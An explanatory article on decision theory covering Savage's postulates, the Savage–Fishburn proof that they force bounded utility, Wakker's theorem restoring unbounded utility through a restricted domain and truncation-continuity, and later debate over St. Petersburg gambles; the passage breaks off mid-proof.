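# Wakker's theorem on unbounded utility in Savage's decision theory

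## Why do Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded?

Subjective expected utility theory is an account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person has a probability for every event, which expresses how confident she is that it will happen, and a utility for every outcome, which measures how good it is to her. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by her probabilities. The theory's best-known foundation is *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954), by the American statistician Leonard Savage. He started from a person's preferences, laid down seven postulates (or axioms) about them, and derived both her probabilities and her utilities.

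Some years after the first edition, Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn noticed that Savage's postulates require utility to be bounded, a consequence he had not intended. This means that no outcome can have a utility above one fixed number or below another. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, later proved that utility can be unbounded if the person does not have to rank every conceivable option.

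### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's theory, a state of the world is a description of everything relevant that the person is uncertain about. An event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two options that lead to the same consequence in every state count as one act. The person's preference relation specifies, for any two acts, whether she prefers one of them or is indifferent.

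Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this with a race between three horses, A, B and C. The states are the three possible winners, the consequences are sums of money, and the acts are betting tickets. A ticket that pays $100 if A wins and nothing otherwise is the function that assigns $100 to the first state and $0 to the other two. A gift of $25 is a constant act, because it has the same consequence whichever horse wins. Constant acts define preferences among consequences, so preferring $100 to $25 means preferring a gift of $100 to a gift of $25. A step act is an act with finitely many different consequences, each on an event. Every act is a step act when there are only three horses, but an act can have infinitely many consequences when there are infinitely many states.

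Besides the seven postulates, Savage's set-up assumes that every function from states to consequences counts as an act, so the person must rank them all. Savage's own example shows how demanding this is. You have broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelet, and a sixth egg may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. That makes three available acts, two states and six different consequences (a six-egg omelet, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and so on). But there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions from the two states to the six consequences. One of them yields a six-egg omelet whether the sixth egg is good or rotten, and the person must rank it even though no available act does this.

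Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that Savage's proof needs all constant acts to exist, although he never states this as an assumption. They find the assumption highly counterintuitive. In their example, a traveller has to evaluate arriving by plane at a given hour in the state in which the airline has cancelled the flight. Savage's preference relation has to rank a set of acts, called its domain, that is as large as it could be.

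### The seven postulates

In plain words, and with the horse race for illustration, the postulates are these.

- P1: The person can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive. If she finds one ticket at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- P2: Where two acts have the same consequence, that shared consequence has no influence on her preference between them. This is the core of what Savage called the sure-thing principle.
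- P3: Her ranking of consequences does not depend on which event occurs. If she prefers $100 to $25 as a gift, she also prefers $100 to $25 given that A wins. The exception is a null event, one so negligible to her that she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only there.
- P4: Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather have $100 riding on A than on B, the same goes for $25.
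- P5: She prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: Suppose she prefers one act to another, and take any consequence, however good or bad. Then there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events such that putting this consequence on any one of them, in either act, leaves her preference as it was.
- P7: If she finds an act at least as good as each single consequence that a second act could bring, she finds it at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at most as good", and also when she considers only the states in some event. Someone who would rather have $50 than any of the prizes on a ticket would rather have $50 than the ticket.

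P2 is the one that most needs an example. Pawitan and Lee use four tickets:

| Ticket | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B only | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The tickets "A only" and "B only" pay the same as each other if C wins, and so do "A or C" and "B or C". The two choices differ only in what the tickets pay if C wins, so by P2, someone who prefers "A only" to "B only" must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C".

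P6 cannot hold in a world with only three states. The states have to record more than the winner, for instance the results of an endless series of coin tosses. Someone who prefers backing A to backing B should then still prefer it if one particular sequence of heads and tails would bring ruin, provided the sequence is long enough.

The wording of some postulates varies. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, states P7 with strict preference in its premise, which makes it slightly weaker than Savage's version. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, shows in a few lines that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6, and mentions Lorenz Hartmann's recent discovery that P3 is redundant. Neither point affects what follows.

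### From preferences to numbers

Savage first derived probability from P1 to P6. The person regards A as more probable than B if she would rather receive a prize if A happens than receive the same prize if B happens. To get a number, we divide the states into 2ⁿ equally probable events and count how many of them we can combine before their union is more probable than A. That count, divided by 2ⁿ, approaches the probability of A as n grows. Exactly one probability measure agrees with all her comparisons of events, and under this measure any event has a part with exactly half its probability, or a third, or any other fraction.

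To define utility, we give one consequence utility 0 and a better one utility 1. The utility of a consequence between them is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having it for sure and a step act that brings the better consequence with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Similar comparisons fix the utilities outside this range. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Savage proved that a person who satisfies P1 to P6 ranks all step acts by their expected utility.

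Savage's probabilities are finitely additive, which means that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Standard probability theory uses the stronger rule of countable additivity, which extends this to infinite sequences of disjoint events. Savage, like the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti before him, did not make this a requirement of rationality. According to Gaifman and Liu, he thought it a sophisticated mathematical idea that a rational person need not have mastered. In *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundation of statistics, 1954*, Wakker (1993) shows that the probability in Savage's model cannot be countably additive. He also corrects Fishburn's remark that there must be uncountably many states. There must be infinitely many, but countably many can be enough.

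For acts with infinitely many consequences P1 to P6 are too weak, and Savage gave an example to prove it. Let the states be the positive integers, with a finitely additive probability that gives each single integer probability 0 and the even numbers together 1/2. (Countable additivity fails here, because the zeros do not add up to 1.) Let the consequences be the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1, each with itself as its utility. Now imagine a person who ranks an act f by

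W(f) = expected utility of f + limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of the probability that f pays at least 1 − ε.

The second term is a bonus for getting arbitrarily close to 1. A step act has a highest consequence, which is below 1, so it gets no bonus, and this person ranks step acts by expected utility. She satisfies P1 to P6. Now suppose one act yields 1 − 1/n in every state n, and another yields this amount in the even states and 0 in the odd ones. She prefers the first act, which has W = 1 + 1 = 2, to the second, which has W = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But she also prefers the second act to every consequence of the first, since each is worth less than 1. P7 rules out such preferences. Savage used it to extend the expected-utility rule from step acts to all bounded acts, those whose utilities lie, with probability 1, between two fixed numbers.

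### The St. Petersburg gamble

What remained was the case of acts with no such limits. The classic one is the St. Petersburg gamble. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the prize has utility 2ⁿ. The expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The first n terms add up to n, so the sum grows without limit. The gamble requires only that utility be unbounded above, meaning that every consequence has a finite utility but there is no finite upper limit on those utilities.

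P6 rules out any single consequence of infinite utility, since even a minute probability of it would overturn any preference. Savage noted that Pascal had held salvation to be infinite in this sense. He thought the saying that one's own death is infinitely bad was untrue of anyone who would cross a street to greet a friend. P6 does not rule out the St. Petersburg gamble, because each of its prizes has finite utility.

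### The proof that utility is bounded

The proof of Theorem 14.5 in Fishburn's book is by contradiction. Suppose that a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 and her utility has no upper limit.

Step 1 constructs a St. Petersburg gamble within the person's decision problem. Take an event B₁ with probability 1/2, then take an event B₂ from the remaining states with half their probability, and so on, so that Bₙ has probability 1/2ⁿ. These events exist because P6 implies that any event has a part with half its probability. After n rounds, the unused states have probability 1/2ⁿ, so any states that are never used have probability 0, and Fishburn adds them to B₁. Since utility has no upper limit, there is a consequence x₁ with utility at least 2, a better one x₂ with utility at least 4, and in general an xₙ, better than those before it, with utility at least 2ⁿ. Let f assign xₙ to every state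 in Bₙ. Because f is a function from states to consequences, it is an act by definition, and P1 requires the person to be able to compare it with every other act.

Step 2 shows that she prefers f to every constant act. For any k, let fₖ agree with f on B₁ to Bₖ and give xₖ in all other states. Fishburn is truncating f here, which means replacing every outcome better than a chosen level with that level. Since fₖ is a step act, the expected-utility rule applies to it. Each of the first k events contributes at least 1 to its expected utility. The remaining states have probability 1/2ᵏ and give a prize of utility at least 2ᵏ, so they contribute at least 1 more, for a total of at least k + 1.

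The acts fₖ and f differ only on the states beyond Bₖ, where fₖ yields xₖ and f always yields something better. By P3, those consequences are still better than xₖ given that the state lies beyond Bₖ, so by P7 she finds f at least as good as fₖ there. By P2, the states where the two acts agree make no difference, so she finds f at least as good as fₖ overall. Any consequence x has finite utility, so for some k its utility is below k + 1, and she prefers fₖ to x. By the transitivity in P1, she therefore prefers f to x.

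Step 3 is to improve f slightly. Let g be the act that yields x₂ instead of x₁ on B₁ and agrees with f everywhere else. Again, g is an act simply because it is a function. She prefers x₂ to x₁, and B₁ is not null because it has probability 1/2. So by P3 she prefers x₂ to x₁ given B₁, and by P2 she prefers g to f.

The contradiction appears in step 4. In every state, g yields one of x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on. She prefers f to each of these (step 2), so P7 implies that she finds f at least as good as g. But she strictly prefers g to f (step 3), and P1 does not allow both. Utility therefore has an upper limit. The same argument in reverse, with worse and worse consequences, shows that it also has a lower limit.

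The argument depends on f being better than every one of its possible consequences, so whoever holds f is certain to be disappointed. Whichever state is true, she would gladly trade what she receives to have f back. P7 is plausible for ordinary acts because an ordinary act is never better than everything it could lead to. But when f and g are each better than all their own consequences, P7 rules out a preference between them, even though g plainly improves on f.

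Treating all acts with infinite expected utility as equally good makes a person indifferent between f and g, as P7 demands, but it violates P2, the sure-thing principle. Savage showed this in correspondence with an example that Fishburn printed as an exercise. Let the states be the numbers between 0 and 1 with a uniform probability, let utility be any number from 0 upward, and rank all acts by expected utility, with all infinities counted as equal. Then P1 and P3 to P7 hold, but P2 fails. Suppose two acts share a gamble of infinite expected utility on the upper half of the states, while on the lower half the first gives utility 1 and the second gives 0. The person is indifferent between them because both have infinite expected utility. If the shared gamble is replaced with a utility of 0, she prefers the first act. P2 prohibits this change in preference because the two acts still have the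 same consequences on the upper half.

Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces the boundedness of utility to two features of Savage's theory: there are infinitely many disjoint non-null events, and every function from states to outcomes counts as an act. Step 1 uses both. With finitely many states, every act would be a step act and nothing like f could arise, but P6 requires infinitely many states. Wakker questioned the second feature, which makes the domain of acts so large.

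### How the result came to light

In 1954 Savage believed that his postulates left open whether utility is bounded. He saw that unbounded utility would allow acts of infinite utility, and he was inclined to think that no such acts exist. He considered adding a postulate to rule them out, and credited the first argument for it to the eighteenth-century mathematician Gabriel Cramer. But the postulate would have been inconvenient. Statisticians often treat the penalty for a wrong estimate as proportional to the square of the error, so the penalty is unbounded if errors can be of any size. Savage thought this assumption unrealistic for very large errors, but these are usually so improbable that the simplification does little harm. With a formal limit on utility, every example of this kind would contradict the postulates. He therefore left the limit out and advised caution. He did not find the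 question of whether the expected-utility rule extends to unbounded acts "sufficiently interesting to warrant attention here".

Savage's postulates had always implied the bound, but he and Fishburn discovered this while working on a related theory in which the probabilities are given in advance. Fishburn's *Bounded Expected Utility* (1967) presents an early version of that work, and a chapter of his 1970 book presents a later one. Fishburn published the proof for Savage's own system in the same book and described it as essentially Savage's. Its main tool is a lemma from Savage's 1954 text, which states that two acts are equally good if each is at least as good as every consequence, or if each is at most as good as every consequence. Step 4 needs only the first half of the lemma.

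Savage acknowledged the result in a footnote to the 1972 edition. He wrote that he and Fishburn had found, "to my surprise", that the postulates imply bounded utility, which put his paragraphs on infinite utility "in a new light". The result extended the theorem he had claimed only for bounded acts to all acts, because every act is bounded if utility is. But it also meant that the squared-error penalty, which he had wanted to keep, contradicted his theory.

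The economist Kenneth Arrow found in 1971 that a similar system of axioms also forces utility to be bounded. Wakker writes that from then on there were two open questions, how to extend Savage's theorem to unbounded utility and what is wrong with Savage's axioms. Others had mostly blamed P6 and P7. Wakker instead blamed P1's requirement that the person rank all acts, including f and g.

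## How does Wakker make room for unbounded utility?

Wakker makes room for unbounded utility by no longer requiring the domain to contain every act. The person must still be able to compare any two acts in the domain, and the domain must contain all step acts. It can also contain any other acts, provided that each has a finite expected utility and that the domain contains enough of its truncations. For example, a statistician who works only with normal distributions could use a domain of step acts, acts with normally distributed utilities, and truncations of those acts.

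### The nine conditions

Theorem 2.17 in Wakker's paper is about a person whose preferences on such a domain satisfy nine conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Relation to Savage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak order | She can compare any two acts in the domain, and her comparisons are transitive | P1, on a smaller domain |
| 2. Sure-thing principle | Consequences that two step acts share have no influence on her preference between them | P2, for step acts only |
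| 3. Stable ranking | She ranks consequences the same way given any non-null event | P3, for step acts only |
| 4. Stable bets | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | P4, unchanged |
| 5. Nontriviality | She is not indifferent between everything | P5, unchanged |
| 6. Fine events | A preference between two step acts survives any change of consequence on a small enough event | P6, for step acts only |
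| 7. Conditional monotonicity | See below | Replaces P7 |
| 8. Step equivalents | For every act, there is a step act that she finds exactly as good | New |
| 9. Truncation-continuity | See below | New |

If all nine hold, there are a probability measure and a utility function such that she ranks every act in the domain by its expected utility, which is always finite. Her preferences fix the probabilities and utilities as precisely as in Savage's theorem, but utility no longer needs an upper or lower limit.

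Wakker restricted three of the conditions to step acts because preferences among step acts are the easiest to test. Assuming less also makes the theorem stronger. The nine conditions together imply the sure-thing principle for the other acts in the domain.

Conditional monotonicity takes the place of P7. It applies to an act f, a step act g, and a division of the states into finitely many events. If, given each non-null event in the division, the person finds every consequence f could have there at least as good as g, then she must find f at least as good as g overall. The same holds with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good".

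P7 imposes a similar condition on one event at a time. That is enough in Savage's theory, because we can change g into f one event at a time without ever making the act worse. But the intermediate acts have to be in the domain, and Wakker's domain may not contain them, so he imposes the condition on all the events at once. The two conditions are equivalent on Savage's full domain.

A simpler rule would be that one act is at least as good as another if its consequence is at least as good in every state. Wakker gives an example to show that this is too weak when probabilities are only finitely additive. Let the possible utilities be −1, −1/2, −1/3, … and 2, 3/2, 4/3, …, with none from 0 to 1. Suppose a gamble is certain to yield one of the positive utilities, but each has probability 0. Its expected utility is 1. For any given positive utility, the gamble yields less with probability 1, so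 a step act that never yields more than the gamble must yield a negative utility with probability 1. The simpler rule therefore lets a person value the gamble at only 1/2, but conditional monotonicity rules this out. A step act that yields 2 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3 has expected utility 1. Every positive utility is above 1, so every possible result of the gamble is better than this step act, and by conditional monotonicity the gamble must be at least as good as the step act.

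### Truncation-continuity

The last two conditions deal with unbounded acts. A step act always has a finite expected utility, so once every act has a step equivalent, we can give every act a finite value. Truncation-continuity ensures that this value is the act's expected utility.

For an act f, let f∧μ be f with every consequence better than μ replaced by μ, which puts a cap on f. Let f∨ν be f with every consequence worse than ν replaced by ν, which puts a floor under f. With ≻ for "is preferred to", a person's preferences are truncation-continuous if, for every act f in the domain and every step act g:

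- if f ≻ g, there is a consequence μ such that f∧μ is in the domain and f∧μ ≻ g;
- if g ≻ f, there is a consequence ν such that f∨ν is in the domain and g ≻ f∨ν.

So if she prefers f to g, she would still prefer it with a high enough cap.

Wakker took the idea from the theory of integration. When an act has a finite expected utility, a high enough cap on its consequences lowers that expected utility by as little as we like. When the expected utility is plus infinity or undefined, every cap removes an infinite amount. Truncation-continuity expresses this difference without mentioning probability or utility, so we could in principle test it by offering the person choices. The usual definition of an expected value handles gains and losses separately and then adds the results. Wakker did not use it because he knew of no way to translate the addition into a condition on preferences.

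### Three gambles

Three gambles show what the new conditions allow and exclude. In each, we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and n is the number of tosses.

**A gamble with a finite expectation.** The prize has utility (3/2)ⁿ, which has no upper limit. Since n has probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility is

3/4 + (3/4)² + (3/4)³ + … = 3.

If the prize is capped at (3/2)ᵏ, the first k terms add up to 3 − 3(3/4)ᵏ. The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 1/2ᵏ and each give a prize of (3/2)ᵏ, so together they add (3/4)ᵏ. The capped gamble is therefore worth 3 − 2(3/4)ᵏ.

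The person prefers the full gamble to a step act worth 2.9, so truncation-continuity requires that she also prefer some capped version of the gamble to that act. With k = 10 the capped gamble is worth about 2.887, which is too little. With k = 11 it is worth about 2.916, so a cap at (3/2)¹¹, or roughly 86.5, is high enough. For a step act worth 2.99, we need k = 19. Some cap is high enough for any step act worth less than 3. Any step act worth exactly 3 is a step equivalent of the gamble, so the gamble can be in the domain.

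The St. Petersburg gamble gives a prize of utility 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the prizes are capped at utility 2ᵏ, the gamble is worth k + 1. Suppose the full gamble had a step equivalent, a step act exactly as good as the gamble, worth some finite number c. For a large enough k, k + 1 is greater than c, so the person prefers the capped gamble to the step equivalent. By conditional monotonicity, the full gamble is at least as good as the capped one, so she must also prefer the full gamble to the step equivalent, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally good. The St. Petersburg gamble therefore has no step equivalent, and the domain cannot contain it.

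Truncation-continuity alone would not exclude this gamble. Someone could prefer it to every step act, and for any given step act, she would still prefer the gamble if it were capped high enough. Wakker remarks that acts of infinite expected utility are not a serious problem for theorems of this kind, unlike acts whose expected utility is undefined.

**A gamble with St. Petersburg gains and losses.** Suppose an extra coin toss in the St. Petersburg gamble decides whether the person receives 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ. The gains contribute plus infinity to the expected utility and the losses minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. Because the gains and losses match, she might consider the gamble as good as a sure utility of 0, which would give it a step equivalent. Conditional monotonicity does not rule this out either. It never applies between this gamble and a step act, because the gamble has no worst or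 best consequence to compare.

But if the gamble is as good as 0, she prefers it to a sure utility of −1, and truncation-continuity requires that she still do so under some cap. Cap the gains at 2ᵏ, and for the moment put a floor of −2ᵐ under the losses. This gives a step act worth

(k + 1)/2 − (m + 1)/2 = (k − m)/2.

Without the floor, the capped gamble is at most as good as the step act for every m. The step act is worth −1 when m = k + 2, and less when m is larger. The capped gamble has an expected utility of minus infinity, so it is worse than every step act. This holds however high the cap is, so truncation-continuity excludes the original gamble.

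### The proof in three stages

**Stage 1: step acts.** Conditions 1 to 6 are enough for Savage's derivation of probability, and of utility for step acts, so Wakker takes it over. (Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, later gave a simpler derivation of this part, with two weaker conditions in place of P6.)

E(f) denotes the expected utility of f. For any act f in the domain, V(f) is defined as the expected utility of its step equivalents, which is the same for all of them because the person is indifferent between them. By transitivity, she prefers one act to another exactly when its V is higher. It remains to prove that V(f) = E(f) for every act f in the domain.

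**Stage 2 covers bounded acts.** Suppose f never yields anything worse than ν or better than μ. We set the utility of ν at 0 and that of μ at 1, divide the range between them into m equal intervals, and let Aᵢ be the event that the utility of f falls between (i − 1)/m and i/m.

We can bound f between two step acts that yield only ν and μ. Within each Aᵢ, the lower act yields μ on a fraction (i − 1)/m of the event's probability, and the upper act yields μ on a fraction i/m. With four slices, for example, the lower act yields μ on half of the event where f has a utility between 1/2 and 3/4, and the upper act yields μ on three quarters of it. Savage's events can be divided in any proportion, so both step acts exist even if no consequence has a utility between 0 and 1.

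Given Aᵢ, every consequence of f is at least as good as the lower act and at most as good as the upper act. By conditional monotonicity, V(f) lies between the expected utilities of the two step acts. E(f) also lies between them. These expected utilities are 1/m apart, and m can be as large as we like, so V(f) = E(f).

**Stage 3: unbounded acts.** Suppose f is bounded below but not above. We can still construct step acts at most as good as f by choosing a level μ, letting the step act yield μ wherever f yields something better, and treating the other states as in stage 2. As we raise μ and make the slices thinner, the expected utilities of these step acts approach E(f). So V(f) ≥ E(f), and E(f) is finite because V(f) is. Similarly, V(f) ≤ E(f) for any act bounded above.

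Now let f be any act in the domain, possibly unbounded on both sides. Truncation-continuity completes the proof as follows.

- *E(f) is defined.* If it were not, the losses would contribute minus infinity, so utility would have no lower limit and there would be a step act g worse than f. By truncation-continuity, f∧μ ≻ g for some μ. But f∧μ is bounded above and its expected utility is minus infinity, so V(f∧μ) would have to be minus infinity too. This is impossible, because V is always finite.
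- *V(f) is not greater than E(f).* If it were, there would be a step act g with V(f) > E(g) > E(f). By truncation-continuity, V(f∧μ) > E(g) for some μ. But f∧μ is bounded above, so V(f∧μ) ≤ E(f∧μ) ≤ E(f) < E(g), which is a contradiction.
- *V(f) is not less than E(f).* The argument is the same, with floors instead of caps.

So V(f) = E(f), and both are finite.

Most of the conditions are also necessary. Anyone who ranks acts by finite expected utilities satisfies conditions 1 to 5 and conditional monotonicity, and also satisfies truncation-continuity if the domain contains enough truncations. Condition 6 is not necessary, because it requires a rich set of states and a person can maximise expected utility without one. If the set of states is that rich, the person must also have step equivalents.

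### What forces utility to be bounded

The theorem supports Wakker's view that P6 and P7 are not the main reason utility is bounded in Savage's theory. It keeps all of Savage's postulates except the requirement that the person rank every act, and it allows utility to be unbounded. With unbounded utility, that requirement would force her to rank acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, and Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank them all. He credited the mathematician Karl Menger with noticing the underlying problem in 1934. He also agreed with the economists Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler that completeness over a large set of acts is the most questionable assumption in decision theory.

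Wakker's theorem shows that dropping Savage's requirement that preferences cover all acts is enough to allow unbounded utility. The proof that utility must be bounded has other premises too, and giving up one of those might also block it.

Savage had not noticed that his axioms limit utility, so Wakker constructed an example (Example 4.7) to check that his own conditions do not. The states are the numbers from 0 to 1, with a uniform probability. The consequences are all the real numbers, each with itself as its utility. The domain consists of the step acts, any collection of acts with finite expected utility, and the truncations of those acts. A person who ranks this domain by expected utility satisfies all nine conditions, and her utility has no limit in either direction, so the conditions cannot imply one. The uniform probability is countably additive, which Savage's model does not allow.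 Wakker can use it because his theorem does not require every set of states to be an event.

### Is the domain defined in a circle?

To describe a person's preferences, we first have to say which acts they are about. But whether an act satisfies truncation-continuity depends on her preferences. Wakker admitted that there is some circularity in this presentation, which he had chosen for brevity, and in Remark 4.9 he explained how to avoid it by building up the domain in order:

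1. Start with the step acts.
2. Add bounded acts.
3. Add an act that is bounded below only if there is a step act that the person prefers to all the step acts it dominates. For acts that are bounded above, reverse the comparison.
4. Add an act that is unbounded on both sides only if its truncations qualify under rule 3.

Each rule uses either no preferences or only preferences among acts already in the domain. The gamble that pays (3/2)ⁿ qualifies because every step act it dominates is worth less than 3, so the person prefers a step act worth 3 to all of them. The St. Petersburg gamble dominates step acts worth k + 1 for every k, so she prefers no single step act to all of them. The gamble with both gains and losses fails because capping its gains still leaves its St. Petersburg losses.

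### Earlier attempts and later uses

Morris DeGroot allowed unbounded utility in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), for gambles with known probabilities. He derived utilities from preferences among bounded gambles, then used those utilities to pick out the gambles with finite expected utility. Wakker objected that this does not define the domain in terms of preferences, so we cannot test the conditions directly. He thought DeGroot's approach lacked truncation-continuity.

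Fishburn's *The Foundations of Expected Utility* (1982), also about known probabilities, came closer. One of its axioms resembles truncation-continuity, but Fishburn removes the outcomes beyond the chosen level and spreads their probability proportionally over the remaining outcomes. This can change a gamble too much if probabilities are only finitely additive. In Wakker's example, a gamble yields 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise one of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each with probability 0. Its expected utility is 1/2, so a sure 3/4 is better. Raising every outcome below ν to ν increases the expected utility only to 1/2 + ν/2, so the sure 3/4 is still better if ν is below 1/2. But if we remove the outcomes below ν instead, the outcome 1 gets all the probability, and the gamble becomes better than the sure 3/4 however low ν is. A person who maximises expected utility can therefore violate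 Fishburn's axiom. Spinu and Wakker (2012) point out in *Expected Utility without Continuity* that Fishburn also needed a larger domain, which had to contain every probability mixture of its gambles.

Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, worked in Savage's setting and had already identified the complete ranking of all acts as the assumption to relax. Toulet also tried to compare acts of infinite expected utility. Wakker considered this the only attempt of its kind but found that it left many problems open, including how to formally define which acts may be compared and what happens when utility is unbounded both above and below.

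Wakker's method also works outside Savage's theory. It starts with a theorem about step acts, uses monotonicity to extend it to bounded acts, and then uses truncation-continuity to extend it to unbounded acts of finite value. Wakker applied this method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, in which the probabilities are known, and to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's, in which each state leads to a lottery with known probabilities. He also applied it to theories that depart from expected utility, such as John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, in which people transform the probabilities before using them to weight outcomes. If the possible utilities form an interval, the simpler state-by-state rule can replace conditional monotonicity.

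Later authors have used truncation-continuity for other purposes. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022) studies someone who cannot yet conceive of the objects she will encounter, such as future technologies, but can still bet on whether the next one will be new. Schipper derives that person's probability of novelty from such bets, using a theorem from Wakker's 1989 book that has truncation-continuity as one of its seven conditions. Savage's theorem does not suit this purpose because its probabilities are only finitely additive and can never be concentrated on a single state. Schipper notes that the 1993 paper would give an even stronger result.

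## Is it legitimate to leave St. Petersburg gambles out?

The simplest objection to Wakker's theorem is that people can think about the gambles it leaves out. Someone may suspect that she is being offered a St. Petersburg gamble and have a view on whether to accept it. A theory of preference that doesn't cover her choice seems incomplete.

In the online post *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway describes his revision of Savage's axioms, which met the same objection. He starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds others as limits of these. He says that any preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy his, with the same probabilities and utilities, but that his also allow unbounded utility. Unlike Wakker's theorem, his axioms include the St. Petersburg gamble and give it infinite utility. The drawback is that all gambles of infinite utility count as equally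 good, even if one yields a unit more than another in every state, and he accepts that Savage's P2 then fails. He excludes gambles whose expected utility is undefined, such as a St. Petersburg gamble in which every second prize is a loss.

He defends this exclusion by noting that not every function has an integral. An expected utility is an integral, which for a function on the number line is the area under its curve. The sine function has an area over any finite stretch of the line, but the running total from 0 swings between 0 and 2 forever. Mathematicians define the integral for simple functions, extend it by limits where they can, and accept that some functions have none, rather than concluding that the real numbers must be bounded. The analogy explains why a gamble might have no value, but not what a person should do when she has to accept or refuse such a gamble.

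A commenter under the post pressed this point with the example of a stranger who says he is God and asks you for $1,000 to play a game with undefined expected utility. Unless you give his claim zero credence, paying him gives you some chance of playing, so the expected utility of paying is undefined too. Kennaway answered that such games are outside the scope of utility theory, and that one can say "yes, but what if?" to anything. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and the commenter compared Kennaway's answer to claiming to have got around the theorem by ignoring the elections in which a system breaks one of them. Restricting the domain is a respectable response to Arrow's theorem, because majority voting works well if all voters rank the candidates by how close they are to the voter's own position on a single left-right scale. But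 this helps only in elections where voters do so.

Kennaway had a better reply: he excludes fewer gambles than Savage does. Savage's axioms exclude every gamble with unbounded utility, even one with a finite expected utility, such as the gamble that pays (3/2)ⁿ. Anyone who wants to rank every act must give up either unbounded utility or one of Savage's postulates. The commenter was content to give up unbounded utility.

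Another critic, who writes as Sniffnoy, had argued earlier that Savage meant people to be able to compare any acts they can construct. These include St. Petersburg gambles, because any function from states to consequences is an act in Savage's theory. Savage also starts without probabilities, so anyone who wants to exclude some acts must say which ones without mentioning their expected utility. Kennaway replied that he was still thinking about how to do that. Wakker had already done it in 1993 with truncation-continuity, which refers only to preferences. Sniffnoy was right about Savage's set-up, but Savage chose it before he knew that it limits utility, so his choice is not evidence that he thought utility should be bounded.

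### Swapping two St. Petersburg tickets

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, make a more formal case against the preferences that lead to the St. Petersburg paradox. In their example, Lin values every extra dollar as much as the last. She owns ticket A, a St. Petersburg gamble that pays $2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Someone in another town offers her $100 plus ticket B, the same gamble on a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The trip costs $50, so the swap would leave her $50 ahead, and she goes. When she arrives, she learns that ticket B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so ticket B pays only $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would now get for it, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

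Lin was not unlucky. Any result for coin B would have given ticket B a finite prize, and she would have kept ticket A.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. It applies to any division of the states into countably many non-null events. If a person finds one act at least as good as another given each event, she must find it at least as good overall. If she also strictly prefers it given at least one event, she must strictly prefer it overall. Savage's sure-thing principle amounts to the same rule for finitely many events. Lin prefers ticket A given any result for coin B, and she prefers ticket B given any result for coin A. The countable principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

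Decision theorists already use the arguments for the principle to defend Savage's version. A person who violates the principle can follow her preferences at every step and still end up worse off than she was certain to be under another plan. She may also pay to avoid information. In a variant of the story, the owner of ticket B will visit Lin, tell her what ticket A pays, and let her swap it for ticket B if she adds $100. Lin knows that, whatever she learns, she will want to swap. Before the visit, the swap looks like a bad deal to her, so she pays $50 to keep him from coming, although she could have let him come and kept her ticket for free.

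Some philosophers reply that a person's choices at different times are like the moves of different players, so each choice can be rational even if the sequence is ruinous. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would undermine the finite principle just as much. The finite principle is one of Wakker's nine conditions, and their argument is addressed to people who accept it for these reasons.

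### The principle when expected utilities are finite

Lin gets into trouble because ticket A is worth more to her than anything ticket B could yield. If probability is countably additive, no act in Wakker's domain is better than all its consequences. Suppose instead that both tickets yield utility (3/2)ⁿ, so that each is worth 3. Suppose also that the bonus for swapping is 0.2 and the trip lowers her utility by 0.1. If coin B first lands heads on toss 1 or 2, ticket B and the bonus are worth at most 2.45, and Lin keeps ticket A. If it takes three tosses or more, they are worth at least 3.575, and she swaps. The information helps her, because the trip is worth about 3.89 to her, compared with 3 for staying at home and 3.1 for committing to the swap in advance.

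The general proof is short. Let C₁, C₂, … be the events, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and let E(f | Cᵢ) be the expected utility of f given Cᵢ. If probability is countably additive and f has a finite expected utility, then

E(f) = p₁E(f | C₁) + p₂E(f | C₂) + …

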